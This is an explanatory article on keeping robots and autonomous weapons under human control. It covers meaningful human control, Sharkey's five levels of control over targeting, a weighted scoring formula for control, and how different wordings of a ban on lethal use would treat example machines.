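# Keeping Robots Under Human Control: Limits on Lethal Use and Clear Chains of Command

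## What the three requirements are and where they come from

People who write rules for robots, whether for an army, a police force or a delivery company, keep returning to three requirements: a human stays in control of the machine, nobody uses it to kill, and it is clear who may give it orders. These requirements appear in draft treaties, defence directives, research codes and contracts, though rarely all together or in the same words. Armies usually want human control but do not intend to give up lethal force. A robotics laboratory may refuse all weapons work but never discuss who commands its machines.

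### Robots, autonomy and the loop

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, collected much of the vocabulary in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He described a robot as a machine that senses, "thinks" and acts. Its sensors detect some of its surroundings, a processor works out a response, and motors, arms or guns carry it out. Autonomy is the degree to which this process runs without a person. Heyns distinguished it from automation, in which a machine such as a household appliance works in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous machine has to cope with an open setting, and its actions may be hard to predict, above all in a war or when it meets other autonomous machines. Calling a machine autonomous does not imply that it has free will or moral agency.

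Human control over a robot is usually described in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can watch and veto, and a person out of the loop has no part once the machine is running. Heyns pointed out that a robot's processing often takes nanoseconds and may rest on data that the supervisor has no practical way to inspect, in which case a person on the loop has no effective veto. Some also speak of a "wider loop", in which people at least program the goals and switch the machine on. This is a very low standard because, as the British campaign group Article 36 noted in *Killer Robots* (2013), nobody envisages even a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human who sets some parameters of its mission.

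An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns, who called such weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", took this definition from common ground between the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses similar wording but adds "identify" before "select and engage". Neither definition depends on how intelligent the machine is, so a sea mine that launches a torpedo at a passing ship can qualify. In the GGE, or Group of Governmental Experts, states draft the elements of a possible instrument on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group adopted its report in September 2026, and in November states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer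 robots' pact* (2026).

A chain of command is the ordered line of people through whom authority and responsibility pass from the top to the operator. Armies have long been legally required to have one, and Heyns cited the Hague Convention's requirement that combatants have a person in command of them. Robots complicate this because they respond to whoever holds the control link, whereas a soldier can recognise a superior and query a strange order. Heyns listed hacking and capture among the risks for that reason. Besides deciding who should give orders, somebody therefore has to make the robot reject orders from anyone else.

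### From the robot's conduct to people's duties

The best-known rules for robots are the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 short story "Runaround." A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. These laws contain rough versions of two of the modern requirements, the limit on killing and subordination to people. They lack the third, clear command, because Asimov's robots must obey human beings in general. Read literally, this means a robot must obey a thief as well as its owner.

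Asimov's three laws are all addressed to the robot, which later writers changed. In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed replacing them with "three laws of responsible robotics". They objected to Asimov's laws partly on technical grounds, because robots of the time could not reliably recognise a human being, let alone read a person's intentions, and coped badly with open-ended speech. But Murphy and Woods put more weight on what happens after an accident. The legal system treats the robot as a product. The people affected look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it, and they expect that person to explain the decision and bear the consequences if the explanation is poor, which a robot cannot do.

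So they replaced the ban on harm with a duty on the deployer, who may not deploy a robot unless the people and the machine, as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They replaced obedience with the rule that a robot must "respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". It might ignore a hacker completely, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. This rule is close to a chain of command written into the machine's behaviour, and it is the clearest early source for the requirement that orders come only from the right people. They also let the robot protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly when people need to take it.

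Murphy and Woods thought a human should not always have the last word. They accepted that when reaction times are very short, a pilot might be unable to override software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. Interpreting "human control" as a right to override everything can therefore conflict with safety.

A British group reached a similar position a year later. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, brought together specialists in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group produced five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). Bryson, one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*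 (2016) that the organisers acted partly out of fear that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food.

The drafters meant the first three rules as corrections of Asimov. On killing, they reasoned that a robot is not a responsible party, so when one is used to kill, people do the killing. The rule therefore concerns design, and holds that nobody should build a robot solely or mainly to injure or kill people, "except in the interests of national security". By Bryson's account, most of those present had pacifist sympathies and would have liked no exception. But armies already used robots as weapons, and the group accepted that it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. The exception left a rule against robot weapons in civil society, where the drafters were strict. They struck out a phrase that would have secured the right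 of manufacturers and owners to build in "self-defence" capabilities, and concluded that nobody should arm a robot to protect the robot.

The exception is very wide and has been criticized. *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (Sharkey, 2017) challenged the principle on ethical and legal grounds, focusing on security and armed conflict. Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where one of the drafters worked, is stricter. Under its *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics*, it will not support work whose purpose is to harm humans "for any reason".

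The remaining rules complete the shift to human duties. Humans are the responsible agents, robots are products that must be safe and secure, nobody should disguise a robot's machine nature to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues based that last rule on something like the British register of car keepers, which gives an injured person a place to start. The idea is useful but narrower than clear command, because the register identifies who is responsible for a car in the first instance without settling who may drive it at a given time.

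Some of the reasons for moving the rules from machines to people have dated. Machines in 2026 recognise people and follow spoken instructions far better than they did in 2009, so an argument based on their incompetence gets weaker every year. The argument from responsibility does not depend on competence. A court cannot usefully punish a robot, and a rule that binds only the robot leaves its maker, owner and commander free to blame it. Rules about the machine's behaviour are still useful as specifications that some person must meet, since a designer has to build in the stop button and the refusal of unauthorised orders.

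### The law of war, Heyns's report and "meaningful human control"

Military robots raised the same question with more at stake. In September 2009, four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which wrote in its *Mission Statement* (2009) that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The next year, a workshop that ICRAC convened in Berlin went further, adopting a statement that at least one person must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision about using force. The statement passed by majority vote, with open disagreement over both ethics and strategy, and even its supporters allowed for exceptions where automation in weapons was long established.

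Three rules of existing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful. Heyns thought machines would struggle to tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering, and that proportionality rests on notions such as common sense and good faith, which may not translate into a program. But he thought a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply.

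IHL does not forbid killing enemy fighters, however, so anyone who wants to keep robots from killing in war needs a further argument. Heyns's 2013 report is the usual starting point because it states that argument separately from the legal one. Autonomous weapons would not act out of panic or revenge, and since they have no life to lose, they could hold fire until someone shot at them. Even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average, it might still be wrong in itself to let a machine determine who dies, enemy fighters included, because no human being would have deliberated about the death and accepted moral responsibility for it. Heyns treated this as an overriding consideration: if it is wrong, good performance cannot justify the weapon. People who judge the weapons by lives saved will not accept that, and field trials cannot settle the dispute because it is about principle. Heyns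 also feared a gap in responsibility, with programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians each able to blame another. He asked states to adopt national moratoria on testing, producing and using such weapons until they had agreed an international framework.

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013 and came out of a dispute over British policy. A minister had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, would be "only a small technical step", and called this "entirely legal" provided that the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 concluded that a promise of human control could mean almost anything. It asked the government to commit instead to meaningful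 human control over individual attacks, so that the people behind each attack would be informed, a person would have to take a positive action to start it, and someone would be accountable for the outcome.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude control in name only. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) bases the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. The phrase spread quickly among diplomats and became less precise. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute,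 noted that speakers had dropped "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the attack, the weapon or certain of its functions. Theories of what makes control meaningful have multiplied since.

### Meeting one requirement without the others

In practice, a robot can meet one of the three requirements and fail another, even though proper human control might seem to guarantee that it has a commander and won't kill anyone it shouldn't. Someone who checks only one requirement can therefore miss a serious failure.

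British forces have armed the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, since May 2008. In the government's account, quoted by Article 36, every use of its weapons depended on commands from the flight crew, under the same rules of engagement as for crewed aircraft. By October 2012 British crews had used 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs. A rule requiring human control would not address objections to drone strikes as such, because these lethal strikes already had a human in the loop and an ordinary air force chain of command.

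Suppose a company runs a few dozen unarmed delivery robots on city pavements. The manufacturer can halt them remotely, the fleet operator can reroute them, the shops that load them can change a destination, and a police officer at a cordon expects them to move on request. People can intervene, and the robots weren't built to hurt anyone, but nobody has decided whose instruction takes priority. If a robot stops across an ambulance bay and one person orders it to wait while another orders it to move, it follows whichever order arrives last. A register of owners would help with a complaint the next day, but it wouldn't settle which order the robot should follow.

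The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles an area, detects radar transmitters and dives on them, fails for a different reason. A general can authorise the mission, a battery commander can order the launch, and a named crew can carry it out and log it, so the chain of command may be flawless. But UNIDIR notes that the weapon operates without human approval of specific targets, so nobody in that chain has approved the radar it destroys or considered who is standing beside it. Heyns listed the Harpy among existing systems but also wrote that no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the report's own definition.

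Some would dispute that the Harpy is out of human control. Heather Roff, who co-wrote the 2016 briefing on the subject, later argued in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that control in war has always consisted of rules, procedures and delegated authority. An archer, for example, can't control an arrow in flight. On that view, a commander who limits the area, duration and type of target beforehand may have exercised control, even though no one approves the final dive.

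## Deciding what human control must mean for a given robot

Whether a commander controls a Harpy depends on what the control is meant to achieve. Anyone setting a standard for a particular robot should decide that first, because control has several purposes and a safeguard that serves one may not serve the others.

### What control is for

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) derived three functions of human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. First, it acts as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. Second, it preserves accountability by securing the legal conditions for holding a person responsible if the weapon's actions violate the law. Third, it ensures that a moral agent takes part in decisions about people's lives, bodily integrity and property, including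 those of enemy fighters.

A human fail-safe can catch mistakes even by a machine that errs less often than a soldier, provided that the person errs in different cases and has time to act. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019) cites tests in which researchers deliberately looked for inputs that fool learning systems. The tests exposed potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily have caught.

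Accountability depends more on knowledge. A commander can answer for an attack that nobody could have stopped after launch, if the commander chose to launch it and understood what it might do. An operator who launched the attack without that understanding may be blameless. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, argued that even good control leaves a gap in accountability. An informed operator might deploy a well-tested weapon that does something unforeseen and unlawful. Everyone would know who was in charge, but nobody would be guilty, because international criminal law punishes only wilful acts.

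Keeping a moral agent in the decision is meant to answer Heyns's objection of principle, not to prevent errors. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise took the fundamental ethical question to be whether people may hand life-and-death decisions to machines (*Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, ICRC, 2018).

Few robots need a person to serve as moral agent, fail-safe and the one who answers for harm. Phalanx, a gun that American warships carry against incoming missiles, does not aim at people, so there is little for a moral agent to decide. A fail-safe still matters a great deal, because a friendly aircraft may fly into range. A delivery robot also involves no decision to kill, but it can knock a pedestrian over, so somebody should be able to stop it and answer for it. A sentry gun that fires at intruders needs a person in all three roles.

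### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the best-known philosophical account of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of everyday responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can violate the first condition, because it may keep someone indoors even when a stranger outside needs help, and brainwashing violates the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a robot as part of the process through which people act, and turned these two conditions into requirements for the people and the machine together.

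Their first requirement, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. They borrowed the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to detect children near a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children whenever they were there and would not report them when they weren't, so a single correct report is weak evidence of tracking. The weapon must also track the commander's reasons, so that it holds fire if the presence of children is a reason not to attack, and changes its behaviour when those reasons change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies the account to people working with robot swarms in emergencies, calls the first kind world-tracking and the second reason-tracking.

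In one of their examples, a classifier performs well without tracking. It learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and labels new pictures correctly. But most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and it relies on snow to identify them, so it would label a husky in snow as a wolf. A robot that passed its trials in one place may fail in the same way elsewhere, so the trials need to vary the background as well as the objects that matter.

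The second requirement, tracing, is that the system's conduct can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly at the time of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to airliners, whose pilots normally leave split-second manoeuvres to a collision avoidance system. A pilot who failed to check the system beforehand may be to blame for a collision they could no longer prevent. If the pilot did check it, and a designer or mechanic was at fault, responsibility traces back to that designer or mechanic.

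This account explains why someone who merely presses "fire" when a computer prompts them controls nothing. It also allows a robot to be under control while nobody is watching it. Its weak point is that it doesn't specify whose reasons count. A shop wants its delivery robot to arrive quickly, pedestrians want it to keep clear of them, and the city wants the ambulance bay empty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track the nearest reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones, as when the robot obeys an order to wait and blocks the bay.

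Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that a system could be under meaningful human control and still pursue wrong goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a rival argument that the reasons that count toward control are those people ought to act on, whether or not they do. On that view, a robot that carries out a massacre as ordered isn't under meaningful human control. The first view seems more useful to a deployer, because it separates the question of who controls the robot from the question of whether the mission is right, and both need an answer.

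Tracking and tracing are also hard to measure. For partially automated cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of behaviour with drivers' own reports. This can show whether drivers who feel in control behave as though they are.

### Levels of control over targeting

The roboticist Noel Sharkey sets out a more practical, five-level scale for weapons in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which he wrote as chair of ICRAC. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted the scale with small changes but reached different verdicts.

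| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Exception for targets planned in advance and for highly structured settings |
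| 4 | A program selects a target and a person can veto it | Unacceptable | Exception for purely defensive weapons aimed at objects |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable | Excluded, unless limits on area and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

The most important line on this scale is between levels 2 and 3, and the usual talk of loops hides it because both levels put a person in the loop. Sharkey would allow only level 2, for psychological reasons. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and stress or time pressure disrupts the slow kind. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever they have been told and ignore missing evidence. An observer may mistake farm tools being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or think a man firing a gun is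 hostile without noticing the wolf among his goats.

A person who only has to approve a computer's choice is likely to rely on automatic reasoning. Sharkey cited an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only approved or rejected it were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that approval is a poor fail-safe, but it doesn't settle whether approval does more harm than good where the computer is nearly always right, because the finding concerns cases where the computer was wrong.

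Level 4 adds time pressure. Sharkey's example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war and killed three aircrew. With a veto, the attack also goes ahead unless someone objects, which reverses humanitarian law's presumption in favour of protecting civilians.

### Matching the level to the weapon and the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini thought no single level of human control could suit every weapon, and they rejected three uniform policies. "Boxed" autonomy lets a weapon choose targets within limits on area, time and target type, but cannot deal with civilians who enter the area later. "Denied" autonomy forbids machines to select or attack targets on their own, which would outlaw missile defences that few people object to. "Supervised" autonomy gives a person a veto, but the veto becomes less effective as weapons get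 faster.

Their alternative makes levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons and allows less human control only in exceptions that states have agreed internationally. Each exception is an if-then rule that sets the level of control based on the mission, its location and how the machine works. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects in a structured setting, a human veto may suffice. The Israeli Trophy system, which shields armoured vehicles from rockets, could operate under this rule, but not where many civilians are present. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make a machine harder to predict, which is a reason to require more human control.

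Small differences in such rules matter. The 2019 version of the proposal, in Amoroso and Tamburrini's report, allowed level 4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". That exception could arguably cover a sentry gun that fires at people. The 2020 version excludes such a gun because it allows level 4 only for defensive weapons aimed at objects.

The proposal still lets a sentry robot such as South Korea's Super aEgis II operate at level 3 in a fully structured setting. The person approving each shot is supposed to notice if someone is wounded or surrendering. But Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves say that level 3 protects poorly against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. An empty border zone leaves less room for error, but a surrender is an ambiguous event that a hurried approver might miss. Sharkey's stricter verdict seems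 safer when the target is a person.

Besides setting a level of control, Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted operators to train on the machine's known weaknesses, and the machine to present its data and reasons in a form that people can understand. In 2019 they judged that deep neural networks mostly couldn't do this, and that weapons that couldn't were incompatible with meaningful control. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many robots that recognise objects by learned vision, at least as weapons.

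A deployer can start from level 1 or 2 and give written reasons for every step down, even though no international list of exceptions exists. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, working with the Red Cross, organised the choice similarly, by who exercises control, over what, when and how. For civilian systems, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, suggested letting the machine decide routine low-risk matters, requiring human supervision at moderate risk, and leaving the final decision to people in high-risk work such as robotic surgery. A delivery robot could then choose its own path along an empty pavement but need a person's permission to cross a police cordon.

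### Is "meaningful human control" too vague?

Crootof imagined three states that all endorse meaningful human control but disagree about what it means. One wants a person in the loop, another wants a person on the loop, and the third considers the original programming to be enough control. At UN talks in 2015, several states called the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". Longer definitions mostly led to disputes over new words. For example, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that operators need sufficient information and proper training, but states can also disagree about what "sufficient" and "proper" mean. Liu and Xu still found no universally accepted definition in 2025.

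Crootof nevertheless considered the vagueness useful. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle and work out its meaning later, as they did with the right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. Existing weapons law also has a broad rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which settled the extreme cases but left room for disagreement over those in between. Campaigners argued that it already covered anti-personnel landmines, while the United States replied that mines which deactivate themselves could be lawful. Vagueness has limits, however, since it took a separate treaty to ban anti-personnel landmines by name.

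The deployer has to define what human control means for each robot. A loosely defined term can help negotiators but be useless to someone who has to approve a robot. Changing the term would not help much. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes "command" instead of "control", and UN negotiators have worked on wording about human judgement and control, but neither one determines how many seconds an operator needs.

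Human control can also be defined too strictly. ICRAC's 2014 conditions, which Sharkey repeated in 2018, include full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Crootof objected that these would outlaw many ordinary weapons because, like Roff's arrow, they can't be called back once in the air. A commander might have to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile that would be safer for the crew and for civilians nearby. Crootof therefore wanted the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to serve as a floor, and would reject any definition of control that increased the risk to soldiers and civilians. People who share Heyns's view that lives saved cannot justify killing by machine won't accept that floor for autonomous weapons, though they have less reason to resist it for a guided missile whose target a person chose.

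### When control before launch is enough

The Dutch government has defended a version of the "wider loop" in which commanders exercise control while they plan an attack. Tracing gives this some support, since responsibility can rest on an earlier decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it for some weapons, such as a salvo of missiles that an operator fires at a particular line of tanks. The missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but a person has chosen what they will destroy. They count this as level 1.

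They judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has marked out. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, but the missile picks them. An early version could only work this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target by laser, which shows that even a military user did not always think control before launch was enough.

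The Harpy is a harder case because it can patrol for hours, during which civilians may arrive or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Roff and Moyes offered a useful test: a person must start the process while the information they are acting on "is still relevant". The same test can set the length of a mission, because control before launch lasts as long as the facts behind the decision remain true. That may be hours on the open sea and a few seconds in a street. A deployer should therefore base the time limit on how quickly the scene can change, not on battery life.

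### Why a total score can mislead

Once a deployer has accepted several conditions of control, it is tempting to add them up. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, proposed a way to do so in October 2026. They designed it for software with which states attack computer networks, but the five conditions suit robots as well. An assessor gives each a score from 0 to 1:

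- **Understand** (weight 0.25): how well the deployer has characterised the system's behaviour across the conditions it will meet.
- **Predict** (0.25): whether the deployer can list the possible targets in advance.
- **Override** (0.30): whether a designated operator can abort at any moment. An abort that relies on a channel which may be down scores 0.5.
- **Time** (0.10): how long the deployer has between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible.
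- **Audit** (0.10): whether a log of each action survives for an outside body to review.

The total is 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A, with weights that Nayak and colleagues call illustrative. Their pass mark is 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With R set at 15, as they do, the pass mark rises from 0.875 when π is 0.85 to 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian.

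The table applies the formula to four imaginary systems, at π = 0.85. The last is Nayak and colleagues' own example.

| System | U | P | O | T | A | Total | Reaches 0.875? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can abort it and there is no time to intervene, but otherwise perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | No |
| Half adequate on everything, but an operator can always abort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | No |
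| Perfect, except that there is no time to intervene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Perfect, except for a weak override | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Yes |

The first two totals are almost equal, although one system is unstoppable and the other is poorly understood. The systems need quite different remedies, which the totals don't show. The unstoppable system would score higher than ten of the eleven real cyber operations that Nayak and colleagues assessed. If π falls to 0.4, the pass mark drops to 0.56 and both systems pass.

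The third system is more troubling because it passes at the stricter mark. Its operator has an abort button that always works but sees each strike only when it is too late to prevent it. The formula gives full credit for the button and deducts just 0.10 for the missing time. Adding the scores doesn't make sense here because more of one condition can't make up for less of another. The button is useless without time to press it, and a perfect log helps only after the strike. Each condition therefore needs its own minimum.

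Nayak and colleagues set such minimums in a footnote, but their proposed treaty language omits them. At π = 0.85, a system must score about 0.93 on override and 0.85 on each of the other conditions, and all four systems in the table fall short of these minimums. Under the proposed treaty language, a state is responsible for harm by an autonomous cyber weapon unless it shows that the total exceeded the pass mark at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the programmed parameters. A state could meet the first part of that defence with the third system. The treaty should require the minimums too.

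Decimal scores also suggest more precision than anyone has. Nayak and colleagues scored a hypothetical well-governed defensive system at 0.91. Three separate runs of a language model using the same criteria gave scores between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. A plain pass or fail on each condition would be easier to defend. The minimums can't be the same everywhere, since a defence against missiles has to act faster than a person can deliberate. A deployer might accept a low minimum for time there if the weapon fires only at objects and someone can still shut it down.

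### Questions a deployer must be able to answer

Sharkey's conditions for operators and the rest of this material can be reduced to a short list of questions. If a deployer cannot answer one of them, that is a reason to delay deployment.

- What could this robot do that would need a person to catch a failure, answer for the result or decide about a life?
- Whose reasons must it respond to, and which of them come first when they conflict?
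- Who, by name, understands what it can and cannot do, and has that person accepted responsibility for it?
- Which decisions does it make alone, and what about the mission, the place or the machine justifies that?
- What facts is the decision to send it out based on, and how long will they stay true?
- What will the operator see, how many other robots will they be watching, and how long will they have to act?
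- Can the operator stop it at every stage, including when the link is down?
- What is the minimum on each of these points, and who can call off the deployment if the robot falls below one of them?

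## Wording a ban on lethal use

A person in full control of a robot can still use it to kill someone, so preventing killing requires a separate rule. Proposed rules differ in which machines they cover and in whether they restrict building them or using them. A small change in wording can decide whether a particular machine is legal.

### Four wordings and who backs them

The widest ban is a no-weapons rule, which forbids putting a weapon on any robot, no matter who aims the weapon or at what. Its backers are mostly companies. In 2022, for instance, several robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose machines. Armies already use armed robots and are unlikely to accept such a rule.

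A purpose rule forbids building robots mainly to kill. The British principles of robotics included such a rule, with an exception for national security, and Bristol Robotics Laboratory applies a similar rule without the exception. The German army came close to this rule in an October 2019 position paper. According to a policy note by Article 36, the army raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons meant primarily for use against people, and left out those meant primarily for use against objects such as projectiles, tanks or ships.

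An anti-personnel ban forbids autonomous weapons that target people but does not cover weapons that a person aims and fires. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for this prohibition in August 2026 (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) also calls for it. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) supports the same ban on humanitarian grounds, warning that people who can neither build such weapons nor defend themselves against them will suffer most.

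The narrowest rule is a predictability rule, which forbids autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot understand, predict and limit. Guterres and the ICRC want this in addition to the anti-personnel ban. It is the only one of these rules that appears in the draft the GGE considered in August 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibits using autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL".

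### The same five machines under each rule

The table applies each rule literally and leaves out the British exception for national security, which would let an army keep all five machines under the purpose rule.

| Machine | No-weapons rule | Purpose rule | Anti-personnel ban | Predictability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot that someone loads with a charge to kill a person | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows |
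| Remotely driven vehicle with a machine gun | Bans | Bans | Allows | Allows |
| Sentry gun that fires at people unless a human vetoes the shot | Bans | Bans | Bans | Depends on the place |
| Anti-missile defence | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows, if it behaves predictably |
| Loitering munition that picks out people | Bans | Bans | Bans | Depends on the place and the flight time |

Police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman in 2016. Nobody had built it to kill, and people made every decision, so only the no-weapons rule covers the case. Read literally, though, that rule would also stop the robot from doing its normal job, because disposal teams often destroy a bomb by setting off a small charge beside it. It would also take away a warship's defence against missiles. And it would not cover unarmed robots that help to kill, such as a camera drone that finds targets for artillery.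 For a police force, a better rule might be that nobody may use any robot to apply force to a person, since that restricts the act rather than the equipment.

The purpose rule depends heavily on the word "mainly". A company can sell a patrol robot with a mount for attachments and truthfully say that most customers fit cameras to it. Article 36 objected that the German version left out weapons with several purposes and those that use "less-lethal" force. A munition that targets trucks one day and people the next might therefore escape the ban. Yet the rule also bans the remotely driven vehicle, even though a soldier identifies each target and fires, as they would with a rifle. The soldier may even judge better because they are out of danger.

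Whether an anti-personnel ban covers the sentry gun depends on how the ban defines "autonomous". The operator can veto an attack, but the gun attacks on its own if the operator does nothing, so it is autonomous under the usual definition. If drafters exempted weapons with a veto, the ban would lose most of its effect, because any manufacturer can add a veto button.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a precedent for regulating how a weapon is triggered. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* points out that the treaty bans anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates remotely. It therefore allows a Claymore mine with a remote trigger but not with a tripwire.

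The anti-personnel ban allows a lot of killing. An autonomous missile that hits a tank also kills the crew, although it targeted the tank and nobody considered the people inside. The ban alone would also not stop a machine from selecting a person and waiting for someone to press "approve", an arrangement Sharkey considered unacceptable because people approve too readily.

The predictability rule gives no fixed answer on the two types of weapon that worry campaigners most. A munition that searches an empty desert for ten minutes might pass, while one that circles a town for hours should fail. The rule also allows a weapon that uses sensors to select which people to kill, provided its users can foresee the effects. It adds little to existing law, since IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and the ICRC sees the draft provision as a way to implement that prohibition.

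Still, the predictability rule bans some weapons that an anti-personnel ban would not cover. One example is a weapon that attacks only vehicles, but whose users have no idea which ones it will find.

The ICRC's own version requires that people can sufficiently understand, predict and "explain" a weapon's effects. The word "explain" could exclude a missile interceptor that works reliably but relies on learned software whose decisions nobody can explain. The draft's prohibition would not exclude it for that reason, although a separate paragraph calls for explainability.

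### Human dignity

Heyns objected that it may be wrong in itself for a machine to determine who dies. Human Rights Watch based a similar argument on two human abilities, prudential judgement and empathy. Prudential judgement means applying broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, while empathy can restrain someone who would be entitled to fire. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that anti-personnel autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

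Article 36 argued that people who decide on an attack can choose to spare someone who fits the description of a valid target. For example, the law of war generally permits killing a sleeping enemy soldier, but a soldier who finds one may decide not to. A weapon that fires whenever its sensors match a profile removes this chance of mercy, which the law does not guarantee.

One objection is that much ordinary killing in war also happens without anyone considering the individual victims. Artillery crews shell a map reference without seeing who is there. If dignity requires that a person consider each victim, it rules out this kind of shelling as well as killing by robots. Supporters of a ban can answer that the gunners at least chose the place and time. With autonomous weapons, as Article 36 describes them, the people who plan an attack do not specify when and where force will be applied.

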